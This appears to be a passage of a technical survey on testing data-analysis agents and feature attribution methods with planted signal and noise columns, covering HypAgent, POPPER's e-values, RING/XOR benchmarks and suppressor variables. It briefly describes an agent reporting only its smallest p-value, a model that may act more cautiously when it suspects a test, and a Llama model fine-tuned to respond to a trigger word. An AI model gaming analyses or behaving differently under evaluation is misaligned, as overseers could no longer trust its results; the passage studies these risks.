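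| Method | Share of claims that were correct | Share of mechanisms found |
|---|---|---|
| picking the strongest correlations | 0% | 1% |
| language model that cannot run code | 18% | 33% |
| language model given importance scores from XGBoost | 20% | 40% |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 31% | 39% |
| HypAgent, the paper's own agent | 47% | 51% |

All the language-model methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the results compare search procedures and do not show what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Even for the best method, more than half of the claims were wrong.

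Describing a mechanism correctly is much harder than finding which columns matter. HypAgent identified a relevant variable for about 85% of all mechanisms but described only 51% correctly. Of the 172 mechanisms it missed, it overlooked the relevant variable in 53, described the wrong kind of effect in 87, and got the size wrong in 32. Correlations scored 0% because the method cannot produce the conditions and sizes that the evaluator requires, though it may still point to the right columns.

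In each round of HypAgent, the model suggests six directions, and the program keeps the one that explains the most remaining variation in a sample of 1,000 rows. The model then refines that direction on the full table, and the program subtracts what the accepted rules explain before the next round. Without the refinement step, the share of correct claims fell by 31 percentage points.

A suggestion must explain at least 2% of the remaining variation to go further. To calculate this, the program divides a numeric column into five groups, so a numeric noise column passes only about once in 2,000 tries. It leaves categorical columns as they are. A noise column with 20 categories would pass about 40% of the time, for the same reason that random forests overrate such columns, and the later steps would have to reject it.

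The same threshold makes weak signals hard to detect. If the outcome is yes half the time and a rule splits the rows evenly, the rule explains 2% of the variation only if the probability of yes differs by about 14 percentage points between the two groups. An effect of six points, as in the example about lost customers, explains less than 0.4% and would rarely pass.

Extra columns made the search harder. With 20 planted mechanisms and a million rows, HypAgent's F1 score, which combines the two shares in the table, fell from 0.61 with 50 columns to 0.45 with 100. More rows raised the score, from 0.44 with 10,000 rows to 0.61 with 10 million.

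The benchmark does not show how much the column names help a model find the planted mechanisms. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mechanisms from the column names and the subject area, and a related model then searched for them. The model that could not run code saw only 1,000 rows and a summary of each column, yet it found a third of the mechanisms. Some of that success may come from guessing what another Claude model would propose. Repeating the test with neutral column names would show how much. The failure analysis also covers only missed mechanisms, so it gives no false positive rate for the null columns or the decoys.

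### Agents that test hypotheses

Other systems start with a hypothesis and have a language model test it. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces P-Bench, where an agent receives a question and a dataset, chooses a statistical test, runs it and reports a p-value and a decision. A hidden answer key contains the result of an expert analysis. Because the data are real, a correct answer means the agent agreed with the experts, who could be wrong.

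*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests a hypothesis by checking several of its implications. One agent proposes an implication, another tests it and obtains a p-value, and the system then decides whether to continue. Stopping as soon as a p-value falls below 0.05 would produce too many false positives, so POPPER converts the p-values to e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect.

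One standard conversion from a p-value to an e-value is e = 1 / (2√p). P-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25 become e-values of 5, 2.5 and 1, respectively. The system can multiply e-values from successive tests, and if there is no effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The system can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 20 and keep the false positive rate at or below 5%. The three e-values above multiply to 12.5, so the evidence is not yet sufficient.

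The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier tests, and an agent can easily violate this. If it tries three independent analyses in each round and reports only the smallest p-value, the e-value averages 1.6 instead of 1 when there is no real effect. The product then tends to grow from round to round and is practically certain to pass 20 if the agent continues long enough. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* raises the same concern about agents in general, because they can quickly produce many plausible analyses and someone then selects the positive ones.

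A tester can check for this by shuffling the outcome column and giving the agent the same hypothesis. If the agent works at the 0.05 level, it should find support in at most about 5 of 100 shuffled tables. Column names can interfere here too. A model that notices that smoking no longer predicts lung cancer in a shuffled medical table may suspect that it is being tested and become more cautious than usual. Neutral names make that less likely, but they also keep the agent from using the background knowledge that would normally guide its choice of tests.

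## Feature attribution on known formulas with added noise columns

Rule-search programs and language-model agents work directly on the table, whereas feature attribution methods examine a model trained on it and score how much each column contributed to a given prediction. In a test with planted columns, the tester therefore first trains a model on the planted table and then applies the attribution method to that model. If a noise column gets the highest score, the error may come from either the trained model or the attribution method.

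### How attribution methods produce scores

Suppose a model multiplies its first two columns and ignores a third, which is noise. For a row with the values 0.8 and 0.5, it predicts 0.4. With zero standing in for a missing value, the common methods score this row as follows:

| Method | What it measures | Column 1 | Column 2 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient (saliency map) | slope of the prediction when the column changes slightly | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
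| Input × Gradient | that slope times the column's value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| removal (ablation) | drop in the prediction when the column becomes zero | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | average slope on the straight path from an all-zero row, times the column's value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Shapley values | average contribution over every order of adding the columns | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| LIME | coefficients of a linear regression fitted to the model's predictions for slightly altered copies of the row | about 0.5 | about 0.8 | about 0 |

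SHAP is a family of programs that estimate Shapley values, because calculating them exactly takes too long when there are many columns. The all-zero row is the baseline, and a different baseline would change several of these scores.

All six methods give the same result for the noise column. Their results for the signal columns differ because the methods measure different things, so the differences are not errors. A test that only checks whether the signal columns rank above the noise columns does not require deciding which attribution size is right.

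### RING and XOR

*How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of ranking test. Most of its tables had 1,000 rows, with columns of random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Two to six columns determined a yes-or-no outcome, and the researchers repeatedly doubled the total number of columns, up to 2,048. The scores below come from the revised version, *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024).

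In the RING tables, the outcome is yes if

|√((x₁ − 0.5)² + (x₂ − 0.5)²) − 0.35| ≤ 0.1151,

which means that the point (x₁, x₂) lies in a ring around the centre of the square. Neither column has a linear correlation with the outcome, because the ring is symmetric. But each column still carries information by itself. The share of rows with a yes is 0% when x₁ is near 0, about 80% when it is near 0.27, and 46% when it is 0.5. A method that scores columns singly can detect this if it looks for more than straight lines.

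The XOR tables are a continuous version of the earlier example with two coin flips. The outcome is yes if

(x₁ − 0.5)(0.5 − x₂) ≥ 0,

so one column has to be high and the other low. The table shows the share of rows with a yes:

| | x₂ below 0.5 | x₂ above 0.5 | All rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| x₁ above 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| All rows | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If x₁ is 0.9, the outcome is yes when x₂ is below 0.5, and if x₁ is 0.1, the outcome is yes when x₂ is above 0.5. The probability of yes is one half in both cases and for every other value of x₁, so the outcome is independent of x₁ and uncorrelated with it. By symmetry, the outcome is also independent of x₂. Therefore, no score computed from one column at a time can distinguish the two signal columns from noise.

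The benchmark's main score is the share of signal columns among the k top-ranked columns, where k is the number of signal columns in the table. With two signal columns among m, a random ranking scores 2/m on average. Over the eleven table widths from 2 to 2,048 columns, this averages 18.2%. Mutual information, which measures any kind of relation between a single column and the outcome, also scored 18.2% on XOR, as predicted.

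XOR is also hard for decision trees. Three splits can sort the rows perfectly, but the first leaves both sides at 50%, so a program that picks the best immediate split would not favor it.

XOR causes a different problem for attribution methods. Raising x₁ makes a yes more likely when x₂ is low and less likely when x₂ is high, so the scores for individual rows have opposite signs and would cancel out if averaged. Passemiers and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute scores.

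### Scores with up to 2,048 columns

The benchmark applied ten attribution methods, including saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, Shapley value sampling and permutation importance, to the same kind of network, which had two hidden layers of 16 units each. Training stopped once the error on held-out data no longer improved. The benchmark also included networks that select columns as they learn, random forests with impurity importance, and older statistical filters. The table gives the average score over all widths.

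| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten attribution methods | 30–34% | 55–58% | 33–36% | 53–55% |
| LassoNet | 35% | 82% | 45% | 64% |
| DeepPINK | 21% | 34% | 21% | 48% |
| random forest | 100% | 55% | 89% | 85% |
| mRMR | 100% | 11% | 82% | 75% |
| mutual information | 93% | 18% | 40% | 41% |
| random ranking (calculated) | 18% | 18% | 20% | 25% |

LassoNet and DeepPINK are neural networks. LassoNet has a LASSO-like penalty that can drop whole columns, and DeepPINK compares columns with knockoffs. The filter mRMR picks columns that are related to the outcome but overlap little with one another. In the RING+XOR tables, the outcome is yes if either of two similar rules holds, each with its own pair of columns. The last design adds two more columns whose sum, plus random error, can also make the outcome yes.

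These averages don't show how sharply the scores drop as the tables get wider. A method that found both XOR columns in every table of up to 64 columns and neither in wider ones would score 6/11, or 55%. The attribution methods' scores are close to this, and Passemiers and colleagues report that most methods did much worse at 128 columns. LassoNet scored 82%, or 9/11. It found both columns in tables of up to 512 columns, so it must have missed both at 1,024 and 2,048.

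On RING, the networks failed earlier, with predictions close to chance above 32 columns, and their attribution scores fell accordingly. The random forest and mRMR still ranked both signal columns above all the others, even with 2,048 columns in total. On RING+XOR, with 256 or more columns, every method was close to random except the forest-based ones, mRMR and LassoNet.

A fifth design drew related columns from a causal graph where seven columns influence the outcome and many others only correlate with it. The attribution methods typically placed only one of the seven causes among their top seven columns. TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for a random forest, placed two.

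Passemiers and colleagues conclude that neural-network methods are still far from reliable when a few entangled columns are hidden among many irrelevant ones. Their results on Madelon, one of their real datasets, support this. Madelon is the 500-column competition dataset on which Boruta found all 20 informative columns. The researchers trained a new forest on each method's top 20 columns and combined two measures of its accuracy into a score, where guessing gives about 0.5. The columns chosen by random forest importance scored 0.97, and those chosen by saliency maps scored 0.61.

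However, the methods do not generally rank the same way on real data. Across eleven real datasets, random forests again came first on average, but Input × Gradient came third and mRMR was among the worst. Most of those datasets have many relevant columns, so a method can miss some of them with little effect on its performance.

### A consensus of several explanations

When methods disagree, they can be combined. *WISCA* (Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés, 2025) tested this on six tables of 1,000 to 2,500 rows. All columns were uniform between 0 and 1, and three or four of them determined the outcome.

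| Dataset | Columns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 if F2·F3/F9 < F17, otherwise 1 |
| 2 | 75 | 0 if F55³ + F5² − F25 < 0, otherwise 1 |
| 3 | 60 | sin(F60) + cos(F58) + tanh(F56) + F1 |
| 4 | 30 | F19⁴ − F21³ + F24² − F26 |
| 5 | 10 | one of three classes, set by 2·F7 + F3/3 + F4 − F10 |
| 6 | 30 | one of six classes, set by 13·F27 − F22 + F16² − 1.5·F12 |

The study trained six kinds of model on each table, from logistic regression to neural networks. The explanation methods were random forest importance, permutation importance, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual search, which looks for changes to a row that would alter its prediction.

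The consensus function WISCA first rescales every method's scores to run from 0 to 1, so that the method with the largest numbers doesn't dominate. For methods that explain single rows, it then averages the scores over the rows, giving less weight to rows with uncertain predictions. In classification, the weight is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A prediction of 0.5 therefore gets a weight of 0, one of 0.9 gets 0.64 and one of 0.99 gets 0.96.

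The measure of success was a hit rate that gives more weight to higher places. A signal column earns 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and the total is divided by the maximum possible. If there are four signal columns, and the top four places have signal columns in first, second and fourth and a noise column in third, the hit rate is 1.75/2.08, or 0.84.

WISCA ranked all the signal columns first for every model on datasets 1 to 4. Simple voting, which counts how often a column is among a method's top few, did equally well on the first two datasets but worse on dataset 4. Voting was slightly better than WISCA on dataset 5, and WISCA was the best of the consensus functions on dataset 6, though not perfect. The geometric mean did badly throughout because a single score of zero makes the whole mean zero.

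Among the individual methods, random forest importance and permutation importance nearly always had the highest hit rates. WISCA's consensus rankings resembled theirs, so it performed about as well as the best individual methods. That can be useful on real data, where nobody knows which method is best.

Datasets 5 and 6 are poor tests because their class boundaries don't fit columns that run from 0 to 1. In dataset 5, the first class requires a sum below −4, but the lowest possible sum is −1. About 95% of rows fall into a single class. In dataset 6, only three of the six classes can occur, and F27 accounts for about 97% of the variation in the sum. The other three columns are weak signals, so ranking one of them below a noise column is not a serious mistake.

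Nearest-neighbour models predict a row's outcome from the rows most similar to it. *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (2023), an earlier study of the first four datasets, reports that these models explained only 40% of the variation in dataset 3 and 52% in dataset 4, while the other models explained at least 89%. For the nearest-neighbour model on dataset 4, a plain average of the explanations missed at least one of the four signal columns, but the study's consensus function, a forerunner of WISCA, found them all.

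Banegas-Luna and colleagues credit this to a factor that penalises inaccurate models. The factor can't be the reason, because it multiplies all of a model's column scores by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. Rescaling the scores is a more likely cause.

A list of only the four signal columns is probably not the right answer for this model either. A nearest-neighbour model measures similarity across all 30 columns, so the 26 noise columns affect which rows it uses, and a faithful explanation should give them some importance. The consensus may have described the table better than it described the model, especially since one of its members, random forest importance, measures splits, which a nearest-neighbour model does not have.

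### Telling a failure of the model from a failure of the explanation

When an explanation does badly in a test, the tester often can't tell whether to blame the explanation or the model. The model may never have learned the planted rule, or it may have fitted the noise. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*.

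| | Explanation highlights the signal | Explanation highlights noise |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the signal | correct | wrong |
| Model uses noise | wrong, but looks correct | correct, but looks wrong |

A tester who compares the explanation only with the planted rule will misjudge both cases in the bottom row. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) therefore judges an explanation by the columns the model uses, even if the model relies on a spurious pattern.

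In the 2023 version, Passemiers and colleagues concede that some of their networks very probably underfitted or overfitted the data. Three of their results suggest that this happened often. One is that the ten attribution methods' average scores on RING differ by less than five percentage points, even though the methods work on different principles. The simplest reason is that they all explained similar networks.

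The networks also predicted badly, and no attribution method can recover a rule from a network that hasn't learned it. With many noise columns, the AUROC was only about 0.57 on both RING and XOR, even after up to 12 hours of automatic tuning per dataset. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random "yes" row a higher score than a random "no" row, so guessing would score 0.5.

The third result is that the network, trained without early stopping on a table of 64 pure noise columns, fitted all 1,000 training rows. The network has 16m + 305 weights for m columns, so with 64 columns it has 1,329, more than one per row. This resembles Freedman's regressions, where enough noise columns can fit any outcome. LassoNet did not fit the noise table even with 2,048 columns, probably because it uses cross-validation to choose how many columns to keep.

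The columns in these tables are independent and uniform, so a newly generated uniform column is an exact knockoff. Even so, DeepPINK's ranking on RING was barely better than random. Knockoffs can limit false discoveries, but DeepPINK still can't find a signal that its network has missed.

The benchmark's conclusion therefore applies to the whole procedure of training a network and then explaining it. An analyst who wants to know which columns matter will be misled whether the training or the explanation is at fault. But the low scores are weak evidence against the attribution methods.

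### Requiring an accurate model

One remedy is to judge explanations only when the model predicts new rows well. Accuracy on the training rows is not enough, since one network fitted pure noise.

For XOR, high test accuracy is very strong evidence that a model uses both signal columns. The columns are independent, so a model that ignores either signal column cannot be right more than half the time on average. LassoNet had an AUROC above 0.9 on XOR tables of up to 512 columns, so an explanation of that network that left out a signal column would have been wrong.

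With other formulas, high accuracy gives less assurance that a model uses every signal column. In the RING+XOR tables, a model that had learned only the ring would be right on about 79% of rows while ignoring two of the four signal columns. In WISCA's dataset 6, a model that used only F27 would be right about 93% of the time. Before setting an accuracy requirement, the tester should work out how well a model could do without each signal column.

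When two signals carry the same information, perfect accuracy doesn't show which one a network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell two images apart. Each image had one shape in the centre and another near the edge, rectangles in one image and circles in the other. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the edge shapes, but it was right only half the time when shown only the central shapes. An explanation that highlighted the central shape would have matched the designers' intention but misdescribed the network.

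That experiment is extreme because the network saw only two training images and either shape was enough to distinguish them. In a planted table, the tester can prevent the problem by making every signal column necessary.

High accuracy also doesn't show that a model ignores the noise columns, so the tester still has to change them and see whether any prediction changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the size of such changes as the correct answer in their framework:

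importance of a column = prediction for the original row − prediction with that column removed.

The tester can remove a column from a generated table without creating the impossible rows that make shuffling unreliable on real data. Nine widely used explanation methods showed significant limitations in tests on simple images, tables and time series.

This formula is itself one of the attribution methods in the opening table, so the choice of correct answer can favour some methods. For the product of 0.8 and 0.5, it gives both columns 0.4, and Shapley values of 0.2 would count as errors. It can also miss signals. If a model predicts yes when either of two columns is on, and both are on, removing one doesn't change the prediction, so both columns get zero although they are the only reason for it.

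### Networks built by hand

Another remedy is to build networks by hand instead of training them, as in XAI-Units. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same tables. Most tables had ten columns, and the researchers scored the explanations of 1,000 test rows in each of five trials.

On a plain weighted sum, every method was almost exactly right, and the errors were nearly as small for the trained networks. The methods differed on harder rules. Input × Gradient failed when an input of zero was informative, as a heart rate of zero would be, because it multiplies the gradient by the input and so always gives that input a score of zero. Its average squared error was 11.9, while most other methods had an error of zero.

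The case closest to a noise-column test is a classifier with inputs that cannot affect its predictions. These inputs add the same amount to every class's score, and that amount cancels when the last step of the network turns the scores into probabilities. All methods correctly gave these inputs zero importance except DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network and had an average error of 62.9.

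The error came from the Captum library, which supplies many of these methods and applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. When Lee and colleagues applied the step as DeepLIFT's designers recommend, the error fell to zero. On the trained network, the unmodified library had an error of only 0.002, so testing only trained networks would not have revealed the fault.

A hand-built network can also make a method look worse than it would be in practice. In another case, where some columns cancel the effect of others, gradient methods had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and between 0.06 and 0.11 on the trained ones. In the hand-built network, cancelling a column switches off a hidden unit, so the gradient is zero and neither column gets credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so some of the gradient remains.

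Zhang and colleagues built larger networks by hand, including one with 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. That network finds the most common colour among the patches in an image by recognising certain colours and counting their pixels. It needs only a few units to recognise an exact number. To detect 5, for example, one part of the network outputs 1 for whole numbers above 4, another outputs 1 for those above 5, and the network subtracts the second from the first. Every pixel of a coloured patch has a known and equal effect on the count, and the background has none.

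The researchers compared each explanation with the pixels that mattered, using an F1 score, which penalises both wrongly highlighted pixels and missed ones. A method passed at 0.5. The results depended heavily on settings:

- Integrated Gradients failed with its usual baseline, black, and passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey.
- LIME scores groups of neighbouring pixels instead of single ones, and it passed or failed depending on the program that formed the groups.
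- DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check a common way of evaluating explanations when the true answer is unknown. The evaluator inserts pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the prediction changes. A trained network may respond unpredictably to the resulting images because they are unfamiliar. When Zhang and colleagues gave their network a similar weakness, the correlation between this evaluation's ranking of methods and the true ranking fell from 0.42 to 0.02. When pixels were removed instead, the correlation fell less, from 0.61 to 0.47.

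### What is lost without training

A failure on a hand-built network proves that the method, with those settings, is unreliable for at least some networks of that type. A pass proves much less, because Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones, and Lee and colleagues give a similar caveat about real-world performance.

A hand-built network is too easy a test for noise columns. The tester can leave a noise column unconnected, and nearly any method will then give it a score of zero because changing it has no effect. In a trained network, even noise columns usually have small weights, so a method can correctly give hundreds of them small scores that reflect slight overfitting. A useful test must show whether the signal columns' scores stand out from these small scores, and a hand-built network with no overfitting cannot show this.

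A compromise is to train a model until it clearly depends on one known input. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. The other words in the prompt serve as noise columns. In the version that gave the fixed reply most reliably, ablation placed all attribution on the trigger word, Shapley value sampling placed 67% there, and Integrated Gradients placed only 4%. In the version with lighter training, no method placed more than 8% on it. The methods were the same for both versions, so much of the difference must come from the model.

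## Columns unrelated to the outcome that a good model must use

In most of the tests so far, the noise columns were of no use to a good model because a program drew them independently of everything else in the table. Suppressor variables are also unrelated to the outcome, but a good model needs them to cancel noise in another column. A method that gives a suppressor a high score may be describing the model correctly, but a reader can easily conclude, wrongly, that the column is related to the outcome.

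### Two sensors

Suppose a sensor on a machine picks up the machine's own vibration, z, along with vibration from a nearby railway, n. Another sensor beside the track picks up only the railway. The outcome is z, and n is independent of it:

machine sensor = a₁z + b₁n

track sensor = b₂n

Dividing the track reading by b₂ gives n. Subtracting b₁ times that from the machine reading leaves a₁z, so the exact predictor is

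z = (machine sensor − (b₁/b₂) × track sensor) / a₁.

With a₁ = b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.5, this becomes the machine reading minus twice the track reading. For example, if z is 0.3 and n is 0.8, the machine reading is 1.1 and the track reading is 0.4, and 1.1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. The column unrelated to the outcome has the larger coefficient in absolute value, −2 compared with 1.

Part of this is due to units. If z and n both have a variance of 1, rescaling the two columns to the same spread changes the coefficients to 1.41 and −1.00. On a common scale, the track sensor's coefficient is always smaller in magnitude than the machine sensor's, by a factor of b₁/√(a₁² + b₁²), but the two are close when the noise is strong. The track sensor's coefficient can also be larger in magnitude than that of a real but weaker signal. For example, if a third column with a variance of 1 contributed 0.3 times its value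 to the outcome, its coefficient would be less than a third the size of the track sensor's.

The track sensor belongs in the model. The machine sensor alone accounts for half of the variation in the outcome and the track sensor alone for none, but together they account for all of it. Among rows where the machine sensor reads 1, a higher track reading means the railway caused more of the vibration and the machine less. The track sensor is related to the outcome once the machine reading is known, so a knockoff method would be right to keep it.

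*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same situation in brain recordings, where one channel contains a brain signal and the heartbeat, and another contains only the heartbeat. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021; XAI is explainable AI) gives a medical example. Suppose a blood marker is normally 10 in men and 12 in women, and a disease that is equally common in both raises it by 2. A reading of 12 then means either a sick man or a healthy woman, so a model needs the patient's sex to make the diagnosis, even though sex is unrelated to the disease.

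### What explanation methods report

The table shows the scores that common methods give the two sensors when the model is the exact predictor. The Shapley values are for the row with readings of 1.1 and 0.4.

| Score | Machine sensor | Track sensor |
|---|---|---|
| gradient, or regression coefficient | 1 | −2 |
| permutation importance (rise in average squared error) | 4 | 2 |
| rise in average squared error after retraining without the column | 1 | 0.5 |
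| Shapley value, ignoring correlations between columns | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| Shapley value, respecting correlations | 0.425 | −0.125 |
| covariance with the model's prediction | 1 | 0 |

Only the covariance gives the track sensor a score of zero. Even the Shapley values that Chen and colleagues call true to the data give it some credit, because it adds information once the machine reading is known. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls methods that credit such columns "suppressor attributors". These methods include gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through a network's layers.

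*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) warns that explanation methods also fail to distinguish suppressors from confounders. A confounder is related to the outcome because it influences both the outcome and another column, whereas a suppressor influences only the other column.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues recommend the covariance, which they calculate by multiplying the model's weights by the variances and covariances of the columns. They call the scores an activation pattern because the scores show which columns contain the predicted signal, while the weights show how to extract it. The track sensor has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.5 with the machine sensor, so its score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.

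After this correction, the scores for an ordinary least-squares regression contain no information about the model that was not already in the data. Each column's covariance with the prediction equals its covariance with the outcome, so the analyst could have computed the scores without fitting a model.

### Why independent noise columns miss the problem

A noise column drawn independently of the outcome and of every other column cannot be a suppressor, because a suppressor must share noise with another column to cancel it. If a tester adds ten independent noise columns to the sensor table, their true coefficients are zero, and a method that reports coefficients passes the test. The same method still gives the track sensor a coefficient of −2. So passing the standard test is no evidence that a method will ignore unrelated columns in real data, where columns usually share noise.

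A tester can plant a suppressor in a real table by adding a random number to each value in a column that predicts the outcome, then storing half of that number in a new column. The new column is unrelated to the outcome, but a good model needs it to recover the original values. The stronger the added noise, the more the model has to rely on the new column.

### Linear models on small images

Haufe and colleagues first show the problem with two channels. The class label has a correlation of 0.83 with one channel and 0.04 with the other. The best linear classifier raises this to 0.92, and to do so it gives the unrelated channel twice the weight. (That channel varies much less, so on a common scale its weight is the smaller one.)

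They then simulated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 rows and 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal was in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor, like the railway noise, was in the upper left and upper right. Each dataset contained 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise. The table shows how closely each set of scores matched the true signal pattern, where 1 is a perfect match.

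| Scores | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| weights of a logistic regression without a penalty | 0.44 |
| weights with a LASSO penalty | 0.65 |
| weights with a penalty on squared coefficients | 0.76 |
| each channel's own correlation with the class | 0.87 |
| weights converted to covariances | 0.96–0.99 |

All three sets of weights were large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, and stable enough there to pass a significance test. The LASSO keeps a suppressor that improves the model's predictions, so it does not solve the problem.

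Wilming and colleagues turned this design into a benchmark for explanation methods, using images of 8 by 8 pixels. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, so a failure to learn the task cannot explain the explanation methods' bad scores. LIME and permutation importance reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 for ranking signal pixels above the rest, where guessing gives 0.5. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Permutation importance and LRP gave more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only signal. When the researchers removed the signal from the lower left, so that the distractor covered all the remaining signal, the methods that assign importance to suppressors became even less precise.

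The best methods scored almost perfectly, which was predictable because the benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is related to the outcome, and all of those methods use covariances in some form. Two of them, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, extend the idea to neural networks and are meant to explain single images. Their explanations of an individual image closely matched the average over all images and barely resembled the image itself. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the overall statistics of the training data dominate these explanations.

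### How often suppressors matter

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that the signals in Haufe and colleagues' examples are unusually weak. They added an artificial signal to between 2 and 38 of the real recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient, and trained two kinds of linear model to detect it. When the signal was weak, some electrodes without it received weight, but they rarely ranked among the top ten. These false positives disappeared when the signal was strong. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives.

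The two results are compatible because the suppressor's coefficient depends on the relative strength of noise and signal. In the sensor example, if the noise is six times as strong as the signal, as the distractor was in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the suppressor's rescaled coefficient is 99% of the signal column's. If the signal is eight times as strong as the noise, it is 12%. Neither study shows which case is typical, and the recordings came from only one patient. Wilming and colleagues concede that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. They recommend simulations with realistic data from each field.

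### XAI-TRIS

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the benchmark to tasks that a linear model cannot solve. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, so the table has 4,096 columns. The images contain T-shaped and L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from Tetris, on a noisy background. The pixels of the shapes are the correct answer.

In the white-noise version, the background pixels are independent of each other, as in a standard test with noise columns. In the correlated version, the researchers blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels are similar. Pixels next to a shape therefore show roughly what the background is underneath it, which makes them suppressors. A third version uses photographs as backgrounds.

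The table shows the signal strength the researchers chose and the accuracy of an ordinary neural network with four fully connected layers.

| Task | How the classes differ | Strength, white | Accuracy, white | Strength, correlated | Accuracy, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | T in the upper left or L in the lower right | 0.03 | 87.9% | 0.02 | 100% |
| multiplicative | same shapes, but they scale the background | 0.64 | 85.8% | 0.04 | 89.2% |
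| moving shapes | T or L anywhere, in any of four rotations | 0.575 | 88.9% | 0.375 | 99.5% |
| XOR | both shapes, with equal or opposite signs | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 100% |

In the first three tasks, the network was more accurate on correlated backgrounds even though the signal was weaker. One would expect this if the network used the background pixels to remove noise from the shapes.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on three kinds of model: logistic regression, the network in the table and a convolutional network, which is designed for images. They explained only test images that the models classified correctly. Their measures included the share of all importance that fell on the correct pixels and how far the importance would have to move to match the shapes. For comparison, they also scored random numbers, the image itself and two edge-detection filters, none of which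 use the model.

Explanations were usually worse on correlated backgrounds, most clearly for the moving shapes. No method was best throughout. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best in the XOR task, where the shapes have fixed positions, but worse when the shapes moved. On correlated backgrounds, the Laplace filter, which simply detects edges, beat nearly all the methods in the moving-shapes and XOR tasks. The choice of model also made a large difference. For moving shapes on a correlated background, the convolutional network's explanations were much better than the ordinary network's, although their accuracy was similar (100% and 99.5%).

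The researchers changed the signal strength along with the background, so the drop from white to correlated backgrounds does not isolate the effect of suppressors. For moving shapes, the signal strength fell by about a third. Only the XOR task used the same strength for both backgrounds.

The edge filter never uses the model and so cannot explain it. Its high score only means that the shapes had visible outlines. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving-shapes results because the shapes had to be very conspicuous before the models could learn the task. Still, a user who wants to locate the shapes has no reason to prefer a method that scores lower than the filter.

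### A correction for nonlinear models

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts the covariance correction to single predictions. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model around the row to be explained, such as one from LIME. It then calculates how each column varies with that approximation among similar training rows.

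They illustrate it with independent signals s₁ and s₂ and independent noise d. The table contains s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, and the outcome depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The ideal model uses the third column to recover both signals. At a row where s₁ is 1.5 and s₂ is 0.5, the slopes for the three columns are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 2, so the suppressor d ranks above one of the signal columns. PatternLocal changes the ratio to 1 : 3 : 0.

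The calculation behind that zero uses the covariances of the whole table, so it holds only if the method counts distant rows almost as much as near ones. In a very small neighbourhood, the columns vary almost independently, and the covariances reproduce the slopes. If s₁, s₂ and d all have a variance of 1, and the weight of a row falls off as a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are in the ratio 2 : 4 : 1. The suppressor still gets some credit, though less than before. A user therefore has to choose between removing suppressors and describing the model close to the row in question.

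In the XAI-TRIS tests, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on the XOR and moving-shapes tasks, except that the edge filters did as well or better for moving shapes on correlated backgrounds. The filters lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges. However, Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings by comparing its explanations with the correct answers on separate validation images. Real data has no correct answers to tune with, so choosing the neighbourhood would be much harder.

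### When the table cannot say which column is noise

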